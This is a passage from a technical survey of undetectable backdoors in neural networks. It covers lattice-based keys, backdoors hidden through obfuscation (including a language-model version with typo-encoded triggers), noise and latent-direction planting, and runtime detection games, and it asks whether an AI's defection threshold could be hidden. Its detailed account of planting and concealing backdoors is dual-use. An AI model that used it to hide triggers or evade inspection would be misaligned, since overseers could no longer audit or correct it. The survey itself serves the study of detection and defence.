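None of this affects the proof that the cosine backdoor is undetectable, which also implies that honest cosine networks are just as fragile as backdoored ones. Anyone can check whether a change flips a verdict, so an efficient method that found such changes in Snoogle's models but not in honest ones would tell the two apart, which the proof rules out. Since the honest classifiers that the construction imitates visibly have the same weakness, the construction is not an example of a classifier that looks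 robust but has a hidden weakness.

Snoogle hardly needs the backdoor, because it keeps a copy of the model. It could train the classifier honestly and still sell its profile-cleaning service by trying small changes to each customer's application until its copy approved one. The bank could find such changes just as easily with its own copy. The backdoor key lets Snoogle skip the trial and error, since one fixed shift works on nearly every application.

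## A backdoor that no amount of computation can detect

The cosine backdoor is hidden only from inspectors with limited computing power, and its key lets Snoogle do nothing that an outsider could not do by trial and error. Bogdanov and colleagues improve on both points in a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power would have only a small advantage in detecting their backdoor, and its key does something that no outsider with limited computing power can do. Snoogle's earlier keys changed an input slightly to flip the verdict, but this key changes every number in the input and leaves the output almost the same.

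A cheat can exploit this when someone relies on a network to compare things. Suppose the bank buys a network that turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the bank treats two photographs as the same if their embeddings are close. The key holder can then take any photograph and produce a different one that the bank's system will treat as the same.

### Three constraints on the network

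The result covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of *n* numbers, by a matrix *A* with *m* rows, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. The entries of *A* are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they stretch or shrink the distance between any two points only by factors within fixed limits. The ratio of the largest factor to the smallest is the distortion.
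- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random matrices of this kind are a standard way to compress data. Johnson and Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that such matrices roughly preserve the distances between points chosen without regard to the matrix. The condition on the later layers is more restrictive. Ordinary ReLU units violate it because they turn every negative number into zero, so the network has to use "leaky" ones, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01. The later layers also can't have fewer outputs than inputs. This rules out most classifiers, which is why the example above uses embeddings.

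Without the third condition, there would be no secret. Since *A* has more columns than rows, anyone can use school algebra to find a list of fractions that *A* sends exactly to zero. Finding a list of small whole numbers that *A* sends close to zero is much harder.

### Sums that almost cancel

Snoogle's key is a list *v* of *n* signs, each +1 or −1, for which every entry of *Av* is nearly zero. Snoogle adds *v* to an input *x*. Since *A*(*x* + *v*) = *Ax* + *Av*, the first layer's output hardly changes, and the later layers can magnify that change only by a limited factor. Adding 50*v* instead alters the photograph more visibly and changes the first layer's output 50 times as much, which is still tiny if *Av* is small enough.

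With a single row, finding *v* is the number partitioning problem: splitting a list of numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. A hundred random Gaussian numbers can be assigned to two groups in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰, and the best of these typically leaves a difference of around 10⁻²⁹. The best known fast method, which Karmarkar and Karp published in 1982, repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference until one number is left. For *n* numbers, it reaches a difference of about 2^(−*c*(log *n*)²) for some constant *c*, although differences near 2⁻ⁿ exist. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better if lattice problems are as hard as the best known algorithms suggest.

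Snoogle needs one list of signs that works for all *m* rows at once. For random signs, each entry of *Av* is typically about √*n* in size. The chance that a given list makes every entry smaller than κ√*n* is about (0.8κ)ᵐ when κ is small, so the expected number of lists that do so is

2ⁿ(0.8κ)ᵐ.

This is about 1 when κ is near 2^(−*n*/*m*). With *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, honest matrices should therefore contain keys with κ around 10⁻³⁰. For such a key, the vector *Av* has length about 10⁻²⁷, compared with about 1,000 for a *v* of random signs.

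Efficient methods do not come close to this. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) analyses one that goes through the columns of *A* in turn and adds or subtracts each, whichever keeps the running total shorter. The total's length settles at roughly 0.63*m*, or 63 in the example.

The same paper shows that doing much better would solve CLWE, the problem behind the cosine backdoor. Given CLWE pairs (*y*ⱼ, *z*ⱼ), a solver could use the *y*ⱼ as the columns of *A* and use a key finder to find small whole numbers *v*ⱼ that make Σ*v*ⱼ*y*ⱼ nearly zero. The solver then computes Σ*v*ⱼ*z*ⱼ mod 1. If the *z*ⱼ are random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If each *z*ⱼ is γ⟨*y*ⱼ, *u*⟩ plus a small error, mod 1, the result is γ⟨Σ*v*ⱼ*y*ⱼ, *u*⟩ plus a small error, mod 1, which lies close to a whole number. The *v*ⱼ must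 be whole numbers because each *z*ⱼ is known only up to a whole number, and multiplying that unknown whole number by a fraction could change the result mod 1.

### Choosing the secret first

Snoogle avoids the search by choosing the signs in *v* at random before it draws the matrix *A*. It then draws each row of *A* as an honest trainer would and shifts the row slightly along *v* until its product with *v* falls in the tiny range allowed. The rest of the training is honest. With 10,000 inputs, the shift changes each weight by about 0.01, whereas the weights are typically about 1.

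The resulting matrix is nearly but not exactly Gaussian, because Snoogle's method is more likely to produce matrices for which many lists of signs would work. Similarly, picking a pupil at random and taking that pupil's class is more likely to give a large class than picking a class at random. If *N*(*A*) is the number of lists that work for *A*, the method produces *A* with a probability density equal to the honest density multiplied by *N*(*A*)/E[*N*], where E[*N*] is the average number for an honest matrix.

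If all classes were the same size, the two ways of choosing would be equivalent. The total variation distance between Snoogle's matrices and honest ones is half the average of |*N*(*A*)/E[*N*] − 1| over honest matrices, so if *N*(*A*) were typically 10% away from its average, the distance would be about 0.05. The main step in the proof is therefore to show that *N*(*A*) varies little.

*N*(*A*) varies because different lists of signs tend to succeed or fail together. Two lists that agree in almost every position give similar results, but such pairs are too rare to add much variation. Most pairs agree in about half their positions and are almost independent. Bogdanov and colleagues found that these pairs cause most of the variation, because their weak correlations add up over so many pairs. The variance of *N*(*A*), divided by the square of its average, is at most of order (*m*/*n*) log(*n*/*m*)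 plus a term that shrinks exponentially with *m*. The distance is at most of order the square root of this bound.

The later layers depend on *A* in the same way whether Snoogle or an honest trainer drew it, so the complete networks are no further apart than the matrices. Theorem 7, the paper's main result, gives two bounds:

- The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most of order √(*m*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors.
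- The strength of the backdoor is at least of order 2^(*n*/*m*)/(√(*nm*) × distortion), again up to logarithmic factors. Here strength means the smallest output distance an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest distance the key holder ever has to accept.

With *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, the distance is of order 0.1 and the strength has a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, before constants, logarithms and the remaining factors, which can reduce it substantially. The square root reduces the strength by a factor of 1,000. With leaky units that multiply negative numbers by 0.01, the proof must also allow for distortion by a factor of up to 100 per layer. A ten-layer network would have a guaranteed strength of about 10⁷, and a fourteen-layer network would have no guarantee, though its actual distortion might be much lower than the proof allows for.

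As with the ReLU backdoor, an inspector can gain a small advantage by checking the sum of the squared weights. Here the advantage is of order √(*m*/*n*), so the distance bound is close to the best possible for this construction. Forcing a row's product with *v* to be almost zero lowers the expected sum of that row's squared weights by one. In the example, the expected sum over the whole matrix drops by 100 from a million, while chance alone moves the sum by about 1,400. Checking whether the sum is low therefore gives an advantage of about 0.03. This test is of little use on a single network, but evidence from it accumulates over many networks.

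### What the experiments show

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small example with Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in ten categories. The first layer of their network compresses each image's 784 pixels to 256 numbers, from which the network computes an embedding. A simple linear classifier using these embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints do not prevent useful learning. They then made all the images greyer to leave room for a scaled-up key, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their illustration, the key visibly changes a picture of an ankle boot, but the changed picture's embedding is much closer to the original's than the embedding of another ankle boot is.

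This shows that the key works, but not that it is hidden. With *m* = 256 and *n* = 784, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57 and 2^(*n*/*m*) is only about 8, so Theorem 7 guarantees neither a small distance nor a strength above 1. An inspector who added up the squared weights would have an advantage of about 0.16. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate of the distance to future work.

They also tested how hard it is to find a planted key, using single layers with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. One method took the shortest column of the matrix, another was the add-or-subtract method, and a third took a random solution of *Ax* = 0 and rounded it to signs. The add-or-subtract method came closest, but its best result in 100 runs was still 200 to 400 million times as long as the planted key's. LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, can find a planted key whose sums are too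 close to zero, because nothing else in the matrix comes near it. In their tests with up to 50 inputs, LLL failed once the key was weak enough.

The keys in the comparison with 100 inputs were far stronger than any that an honest matrix would contain. The formula for the expected number of keys implies that an honest matrix with 10 rows and 100 columns would have a key that strong with probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. An inspector with unlimited time could find such a key and be practically certain that somebody had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that keys this strong are no longer statistically hidden. They think it plausible that no efficient test would detect them, but have not proved it. Every row of one such matrix passed a standard test for Gaussian data, but this is weak evidence because the test checks the overall spread of values in a row and would not detect that one particular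 combination of them cancels.

### Why a real difference in behaviour cannot be hidden this way

Statistical undetectability sounds like the worst case for anyone hoping to read a defection threshold from a model's weights. Yet it limits what a trainer can hide. Bogdanov and colleagues do not discuss defection, but the limit follows from the definition of total variation distance in a few steps:

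1. Since the weights fix every response, a statement such as "this model would stop cooperating if it saw that a tenth of its peers had defected" is true for some settings of the weights and false for all others.
2. Suppose the statement is true of a fraction *p* of backdoored models and a fraction *q* of honest ones. An inspector with unlimited computing power could check it for any model, by trying every possible input if necessary, and flag the models for which it is true. The inspector's advantage would be |*p* − *q*|.
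3. No inspector's advantage can exceed the total variation distance ε. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, use the equivalent fact that the best possible detector, faced with an even mixture, is wrong with probability ½ − ½ε. So *p* and *q* differ by at most ε.
4. If tampering makes every backdoored model defect at that point, then *p* = 1, and at least a fraction 1 − ε of honest models would defect there too. For ε = 0.1 that is at least 90% of them.
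5. If no honest model would defect there, then *q* = 0 and *p* can be at most ε. A trainer who wants all its models to have the disposition must accept ε = 1, which means that an inspector with unlimited time could always tell them from honest ones.

If a trainer gives a model a disposition that honest models lack, the trainer can hide it only from inspectors with limited computing power, as with the signature and cosine backdoors.

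Step 5 would still allow a trainer to put an obvious trigger in one model out of ten and leave the rest honest, since this stays within a distance of 0.1. That trigger would not be hidden in the model that had it, and the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues rules out even this case. They also bound a stricter measure, the Rényi divergence *D*, and show that any property of a fraction *p* of backdoored models must occur in at least *p*²/*e*ᴰ of honest ones. In the example with 10,000 inputs, *D* is about 0.05, before constants, so a property of a tenth of the backdoored models would occur in nearly one in a hundred honest ones. A property that no honest model has cannot occur in any backdoored one. They need the stricter measure to prove that the key stays hard to find after planting, because otherwise a method might fail on every honest matrix and still succeed on a few per cent of Snoogle's.

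Snoogle hides only its knowledge of *v*, since honest matrices contain about as many lists that would work. Even an inspector who could find every list that works for Snoogle's matrix would not learn which one Snoogle chose, because each is equally likely. If κ is twice the smallest value at which the formula predicts a working list, a matrix with 100 rows has 2¹⁰⁰ such lists on average.

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a trainer could use this knowledge honestly, to prove that a model is its own. The trainer reveals *v*, and anyone can then check that the model gives almost the same output on *v* as on a list of zeros. This proof works only once, since afterwards everyone knows *v*. The researchers suggest using a zero-knowledge proof instead, which would convince others that the trainer knows *v* without revealing it.

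### Hardness that nobody designed

The colliding pairs are just as hard to find in networks that nobody has tampered with. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this remarkable, because cryptographic hardness nearly always comes from careful design, and small changes to an implementation can destroy it. Most cryptography also relies on exact arithmetic in finite number systems, which is hard for neural networks to express or to learn from noisy data. Here the hardness comes from an ordinary tool for compressing data and, like that of the cosine backdoor, rests on lattice problems. In their 2025 paper with Vaikuntanathan, they had already used this hardness to build a hash function, which compresses data so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same result.

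So a fact about a model can be infeasible to extract from its weights even though no adversary planted it. That removes one reason to think an unplanted defection threshold must be readable. But the facts in this example are about inputs that the network fails to tell apart, whereas a threshold is a point at which a system starts to act differently. The hardness also comes entirely from the one layer that training does not change.

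## Attempts to extend the proofs to general and pre-trained models

The white-box proofs so far depend on weights that training never changes. An honest trainer draws those weights from a known distribution, so it is clear what a clean model looks like. Nobody has described such a distribution for networks whose weights have all been trained. To prove that a backdoor in such a network is undetectable, one must first choose which clean models to compare the network with.

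Three papers use different kinds of honest model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues) uses models that the supplier has deliberately made unintelligible. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained model with random noise added to its weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) uses models just as training leaves them, but the undetectability of its backdoor is only a conjecture.

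| Work | Clean reference | Status of the claim | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Honest models after obfuscation | Proof, with negligible advantage | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | A trained classifier plus noise | Proof, with advantage tending to zero | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | Classifiers as training leaves them | Conjecture | The inspector cannot train clean models |

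### Hiding the backdoor by obfuscating the network

To obfuscate a program is to rewrite it so that it does the same thing at a similar speed but is very hard to understand. Software companies do this informally when they ship binary code without the source code. Kalavasis and colleagues use a formal version called indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to Boolean circuits, which compute with AND, OR and NOT gates. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm with two properties:

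- The circuit it produces gives the same output as the original on every input.
- If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than negligible advantage.

Suppose a bank approves applicants who have an income and also have either savings or a guarantor. One programmer builds the circuit "income AND (savings OR guarantor)". Another builds "(income AND savings) OR (income AND guarantor)". The circuits give the same output on all eight possible inputs. The first needs two gates and the second three, so the first programmer makes the sizes equal by adding a gate that doesn't affect the output. Anyone can tell the original circuits apart by looking at them. After one is obfuscated, no efficient algorithm can determine which of the two it came from, although anyone can still work out the bank's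 rule by running it.

Obfuscation hides how a circuit computes its answers but not what the answers are, and Snoogle's backdoored model gives different answers from the clean one on some inputs. The solution is a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function that stretches a random seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Snoogle's circuit stores a string *r* of 2λ bits and checks whether part of the input is a seed that the generator turns into *r*. If it is, and the input also carries a valid signature, the circuit gives the output Snoogle wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's output.

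The proof compares three circuits:

1. The clean circuit has no check.
2. The second circuit has the check, but *r* is truly random. There are 2^(2λ) possible strings and only 2^λ seeds, so the chance that any seed produces *r* is at most 2^(−λ), or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for λ = 128. Almost certainly, then, no input passes the check. The circuit behaves exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
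3. In the backdoored circuit, Snoogle picks a secret seed and stores the generator's output as *r*. Telling this circuit from the second would mean telling the generator's output from random bits.

An inspector who could tell the first circuit from the third could also tell the first from the second or the second from the third, and the assumptions rule out both. Kalavasis and colleagues mention a simpler idea that fails, which is to put a hard logical puzzle in the circuit so that its solution opens the backdoor. The backdoor needs a puzzle that is hard when generated at random, but the usual belief is only that no efficient algorithm solves all such puzzles.

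An inspector with unlimited time could find the seed by trying every possible seed. But against efficient inspectors, this backdoor is hidden in the weights, like the cosine backdoor, and infeasible to copy, like the signature backdoor.

To apply this to a neural network, the supplier trains the network by any method, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. Kalavasis and colleagues call this the "honest obfuscated pipeline". Snoogle follows the same steps but inserts its check just before the obfuscation. The conversions round the inputs, so the final network only approximates the original, but the supplier can make the error as small as it likes by keeping more digits. The trigger occupies the last of those digits, so it barely changes the input.

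### What an honest supplier would have to do

The guarantee holds for every training method, but only when the comparison is with honest models that have been through the same obfuscation. A bank that expected an ordinary trained network would see at once that it had received a converted circuit. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest suppliers have good reasons to obfuscate, because customers could then run a model without learning the supplier's methods or training data. They also observe that companies now protect their leading language models by withholding the weights. A bank that insists on weights could refuse obfuscated ones. The requirement of equal size is also odd, since honest suppliers would have to pad their circuits to leave room for a check they don't contain.

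No one can yet do this with a real model. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 that indistinguishability obfuscation follows from well-founded cryptographic assumptions, so there is good reason to think it exists. But Choudhary and colleagues describe it as still impractical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions "purely theoretical". They leave open whether a weaker cryptographic tool would be enough. They also accept that the bank could disable this particular trigger by adding a little noise to every application, without finding out whether the model had a backdoor, though they expect a modified attack could get around this.

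The extension to language models puts an honest model and a malicious one into the same circuit, and a secret code in the prompt switches from the first to the second. Unlike numerical inputs, text has no last digits in which to hide the code, so the theorem assumes a steganographic function that can write a code into a prompt and read it back. For example, the normal spelling of a word could stand for 0 and a common typo for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed takes 128 words, about 64 of them misspelled.

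The formal definition requires only that the code can be recovered, not that the prompt still looks natural, so the theorem guarantees that the backdoor is hidden in the weights but not that the trigger is inconspicuous. This version also omits the signature, so anyone who can decode one triggered prompt has the seed. An honest developer would have to pad its circuit enough to hold a second language model.

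### Adding noise to a trained network

Choudhary and colleagues need no obfuscation. They start with an image classifier that someone has already trained and change only its final layers. If *w* is the list of trained weights for one unit in those layers, the two kinds of model have

- *w* + η in the clean reference;
- *w* + η + ξ*s* in the backdoored model.

Here η is Gaussian noise, *s* is a secret direction that involves few inputs, and ξ is a random number that differs from unit to unit. An inspector who knows *w* can subtract it, leaving either plain noise or noise with a sparse spike. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem behind the ReLU backdoor. As with that backdoor, the inspector's advantage tends to zero as the network grows but need not become negligible.

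The original classifier had no noise in it, so the proof depends on treating the noisy version as a fair example of a clean model. Choudhary and colleagues defend this by defining a clean model by its behaviour. A model is clean if it does its task and has no planted trigger, and any model that always gives the same answers as a clean one is also clean. Under this definition, a noisy model can be clean even if no supplier would ever add noise. They show that small enough noise changes almost none of a classifier's answers if its highest score usually exceeds the second-highest by a clear margin. In their experiments, the noisy and original classifiers agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of images. A detector that never flags a clean model must therefore pass the noisy one. Since it can't distinguish the noisy model from the backdoored one, it must pass the backdoored one almost as often.

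Eggen and colleagues object that this reference is a strong assumption, because training would not naturally produce the distribution that the noisy weights follow. They add that the argument for the trigger's effect relies on ReLU units, while many newer networks use smoother activation functions.

The objection about the reference is serious for a buyer. Suppose the bank's inspector rejects every model that has the added noise. Under Choudhary and colleagues' definition, this inspector is unsound because it rejects some clean models. But if honest suppliers don't add noise, it rejects none of their models and still catches Snoogle's. The theorem does not rule out such an inspector, since it only compares one noisy model with another. Choudhary and colleagues also claim that a detector would do about equally well against the original classifier as against the noisy one. That follows for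 a detector that looks only at the model's answers, but not for one that reads the weights, which the noise has changed. Whether the noise can be recognised in practice depends on how much trained weights vary without it, which neither paper measures.

### How far the tests match the theorem

Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on three sets of images, with ten runs for each combination. On CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the chosen answer 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. On images of house numbers and traffic signs, the average success rate ranged from 60.8% to 95.5%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points, and it fell least for the vision transformer, the newest of the three designs.

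They then ran three published detectors, each of which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model. The average advantage was 0.12. Adding up the results over all nine combinations makes the failure plainer:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged (of 90) | Clean noisy models flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

Only UNICORN shows any sign of working. With ten models of each kind per combination, even a detector that guessed at random would show an average advantage of about 0.18, because the calculation uses the absolute value of each difference.

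These figures show that three existing detectors fail. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, which covers every efficient inspector, including one who knows the original weights. One of the tested designs, ResNet-18, averaged 94.3% accuracy on house numbers with the noise alone, varying by about 0.3 points between runs, and 85.2% with the backdoor, varying by about 5 points. An inspector who knew the expected accuracy could catch most of the backdoored models just by measuring it.

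The planted spikes were far stronger than the theorem's condition suggests. The theorem requires θ, the variance of the spike divided by that of the noise, to grow more slowly than *k*√(log *d*/*t*), where *k* is the number of inputs in the secret direction, *d* is the width of the layer and *t* is the number of altered units. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that expression is about 17, while θ was at least 9,000. Choudhary and colleagues call their values compatible with the condition because θ/*k* did not rise systematically with *d*. But a condition on growth does not limit θ for a network of one particular size. At θ = 9,000, the planted part of a unit's weights is typically about four times as long as the noise. Someone with the original weights could subtract them and see that most of the altered units had moved along the same line. If these models are hard to detect, it is because a buyer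 normally lacks the original weights, a fact the proof does not use.

Further training on a small set of clean images gave mixed results. After 20 passes through the images, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time on two of the three CIFAR-10 classifiers. On house numbers, the trigger's success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 80.4% to 3.1%. Accuracy on ordinary images recovered quickly in both cases, so a buyer could not use it to judge whether the backdoor was gone.

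### Directions that every trained network already has

Eggen and colleagues avoid the problem of the artificial reference by comparing their models with ordinary trained ones. A classifier that can tell ships from trucks must represent them differently, so some direction in its internal activations leads from "ship" towards "truck". After training, the researchers strengthen the weights along such a direction. They claim that every trained network contains directions like this, so an attacker only has to find a channel for the backdoor, not create one.

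With this choice, the proof no longer applies. Sparse PCA is hard because the direction is random and unknown, but here an inspector can estimate the direction from the model itself. Eggen and colleagues also have no formula for the distribution of trained weights, and they describe finding one as an open problem. They conjecture that in some settings no practical test of a single model could detect whether someone had strengthened a direction, even if the inspector knew which direction and by how much. They say they can't yet identify those settings.

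The main argument is that trained networks have many strong directions even without a backdoor. For a matrix of pure noise, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts how much the variance should differ between directions, and anything outside that range would be suspicious. But training pushes many directions outside the range, because that is how a network stores what it has learned, so an outlying direction could be either a planted spike or a learned feature.

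The obstacle here is mainly the inspector's lack of information about what honest models look like, rather than a hard computation as in the cryptographic proofs. Eggen and colleagues assume that the buyer lacks the computing power, expertise or data to train clean models for comparison. The conjecture doesn't cover an inspector who has all three and could train a few dozen clean models to measure how strong such directions usually are.

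The experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, trained to recognise everyday objects, blood cells, skin lesions or tissue types. For each of 16 pairs of classes, the trigger was meant to make the model label images of the first class as the second. It worked 85% to 100% of the time in the backdoored models, with an average of 93%. The same triggers worked 0% to 96% of the time in clean models, with an average of 53%, so more than half of the success came from weaknesses that existed without tampering. The backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary images by up to nine points in ResNet-18 and up to three in the vision transformer.

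Neural Cleanse identified the target class in none of the 16 cases. Eggen and colleagues also tried to damage the backdoor while giving up no more than 5% of the model's accuracy. The trigger's success rate afterwards was

- 44% to 100% when they removed some of the weights;
- 35% to 100% when they capped the largest weights;
- 55% to 100% when they added noise.

Eggen and colleagues conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without ruining the model, but the lowest success rates don't fully support this. For one pair of tissue types, capping the weights reduced the backdoor's success rate from 88% to 35%. The same trigger worked 27% of the time on a clean model, so little of the backdoor's effect remained. The researchers also accept that enough further training would remove the backdoor, since it eventually amounts to retraining the model.

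### Large language models trained end to end

Developers normally train a large language model without a fixed random layer, and they add neither noise nor obfuscation afterwards. None of these three papers proves that a backdoor in such a model could go undetected by an inspector who has the weights and compares the model with others from the same training process. Kalavasis and colleagues' result for language models covers only obfuscated ones. Choudhary and colleagues say their theorem does not depend on the task, but they tested only images and leave open whether a working trigger exists for text. Eggen and colleagues expect their method to carry over to language, but they have neither tested this nor proved undetectability for images.

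A proof would need at least a description of how honestly trained weights vary between training runs, and an assumption that this variation is computationally hard to tell from tampering. Eggen and colleagues name the first as an open problem. Without it, the strongest guarantee for an ordinary language model is the black-box guarantee of the signature backdoor. But nobody has proved that an inspector with the weights would succeed either, and the only evidence on whether one would is how particular detectors have done against particular backdoors.

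## Detecting the trigger at the moment it is used

The proofs so far concern an inspector who has a model but no suspicious input. An inspector who monitors the model in use has more evidence, because the backdoor does nothing until someone submits the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats runtime detection as a game between an attacker and a defender, and works out when this extra evidence is enough.

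### A game in four steps

The models in the game output 0 or 1, like the bank's "refuse" and "approve". They all belong to a fixed class, such as all networks with a given layout.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original model *f*.
2. Chance draws the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees *x*\* and chooses a backdoored model *f*\* from the same class. It must answer differently from *f* on *x*\*, but may disagree with *f* on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
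4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original model with a fresh random input or the backdoored model with the trigger. The defender has to work out which.

The defender has all the weights of the model it receives and can draw more inputs from the distribution, but it never sees the other model. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. If the attacker can't find a backdoored model that meets the conditions, it loses whenever the coin flip selects the backdoored model. A defender who guesses wins half the time.

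The defender has a chance only because step 2 draws the trigger at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take any two models that differ on a few inputs, call one the original and the other the backdoored model, and use one of those inputs as the trigger. The attacker could equally well have swapped the two names, so the defender would have no way to tell which model was backdoored.

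The order of the steps matters too. Suppose there are a million equally likely applications and each model in the class approves exactly one of them. If the attacker saw the trigger before choosing the original model, it could pick an original that approves only *x*\* and a backdoored model that approves only some other random application. Whether the defender received the original or the backdoored model, it would almost always see a model that approves one random application, and a different application that the model refuses.

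In the actual game, the attacker commits to the original model first. That model almost certainly refuses *x*\*, so the backdoored model has to approve it. The defender can therefore raise the alarm whenever the model approves the application, which a clean model does only one time in a million.

### Retraining and voting

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of models is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the models in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

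The class of rules "stop cooperating once the share of defectors reaches τ" has VC dimension 1. At a share of 10%, some of these rules cooperate and others defect. But no rule defects at 10% and cooperates at 20%, so one of the four possible patterns is missing, and the same is true for any two shares. According to ARC, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of weights.

Christiano and colleagues prove that if the defender has unlimited computing power, its best guaranteed chance of winning falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to *d*ε, where *d* is the VC dimension, until it reaches the ½ that guessing achieves. Their proof gives constants:

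- The defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15*d*ε.
- The attacker can hold any defender to at most 1 − ½(*d* − 1)ε, or to ½ if that is larger.

With *d* = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the defender wins with probability at least 0.985, and no defender can guarantee more than about 0.9995. If ε is 10⁻⁷, the upper limit is still 0.95, but the proof no longer guarantees that the defender can do better than guessing. That guarantee requires ε below 1/(30*d*), which is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ when *d* = 10⁶.

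The defender tries to predict what the original model would have answered. With ε = 10⁻⁹, it draws about 200 million ordinary inputs and records the received model's answers. It then predicts the answer to the suspicious input from these examples alone, using a 1994 learning method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. For a class of dimension *d* and *n* examples, this method is wrong on a random input with probability at most *d*/(*n* + 1), here 0.5%. If the received model is clean, the prediction should match its answer. If the model has a backdoor, the examples still mostly reflect the original behaviour, so the prediction should differ from the model's answer on the trigger.

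More examples would improve the prediction, but they would also be more likely to include an input on which the backdoored model's output differs from the original's, and even one such input could mislead the learner. A set of 200 million examples has at most a 20% chance of including one. The defender therefore repeats the procedure a few thousand times, each time with a fresh set, and takes a majority vote. Because the sets are independent, those that contain such an input almost never make up as much as a quarter of the total.

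Voting doesn't remove the learner's own errors, since the learner may get the same input wrong every time. Because of these errors, the defender loses at most 1% of the games with a clean model and 2% of those with a backdoored one, so the average loss is at most 1.5%. These figures assume a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input that the learner gets wrong.

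The attacker's best reply uses inputs whose answers can't be predicted from the answers on other inputs. A class of functions with VC dimension *d* has *d* inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker gives all but one of them probability ε each, chooses the original answers at random and flips the answer on the trigger. The defender sees a random pattern whether or not an answer was flipped, and can only guess. In the example, these inputs come up 0.1% of the time, which lowers the defender's success rate by 0.05 percentage points.

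Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's method can take exponential time, and even with a fast method, a few thousand rounds of 200 million examples would take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no retraining and has a nearly as good guarantee. The defender picks a random model that resembles the received one and compares their answers to the suspicious input. A model's probability of being picked falls exponentially as its disagreement with the received model grows. Christiano and colleagues consider this more promising in practice, since one draw is enough and a defender might approximate it by adding random noise to the weights.

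Operators who don't know a system's defection threshold could use retraining in the same way. They would train copies on the system's everyday conduct, ask the copies what to do now that a tenth of the system's peers have defected, and treat any disagreement with the system as an alarm. ARC argues that ε, the rate at which the system departs from cooperative behaviour, would probably be small enough for this to work, because a system that departed more often would also do so during training, which would correct it. But ARC doubts that the defence would work against a learned trigger, since such a trigger isn't chosen at random and retraining could produce the same disposition again.

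### Defenders with limited time

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can win with any desired probability below 1, as long as ε is small enough. The limit on ε may shrink only polynomially as inputs get longer or the desired probability approaches 1.

A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to find a rule that is very probably right on nearly all inputs. The defender can use such an algorithm for retraining and voting, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

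The converse is false, because some classes of functions can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. One example is a class of 2ⁿ functions that each give random answers to all inputs of *n* bits. An efficient learner cannot write down a rule that even approximates a typical one. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoored function and the defender can always answer "clean". Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is contrived, and also give a more natural class in which defence is at least much faster than learning.

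A decision tree is a flowchart of yes/no questions, each about one bit of the input, and every path ends in a leaf that holds the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach a given leaf *k* questions down. The defender runs the suspicious input through the received tree and flags it if the leaf it reaches is too deep.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, ε is below 10⁻¹⁰ and the defender accepts a 1% chance of failure. The leaves that each receive fewer than one input in 100,000 together receive less than 1% of inputs. The trigger, like any random input, therefore has at least a 99% chance of reaching one of the other leaves in the original tree.

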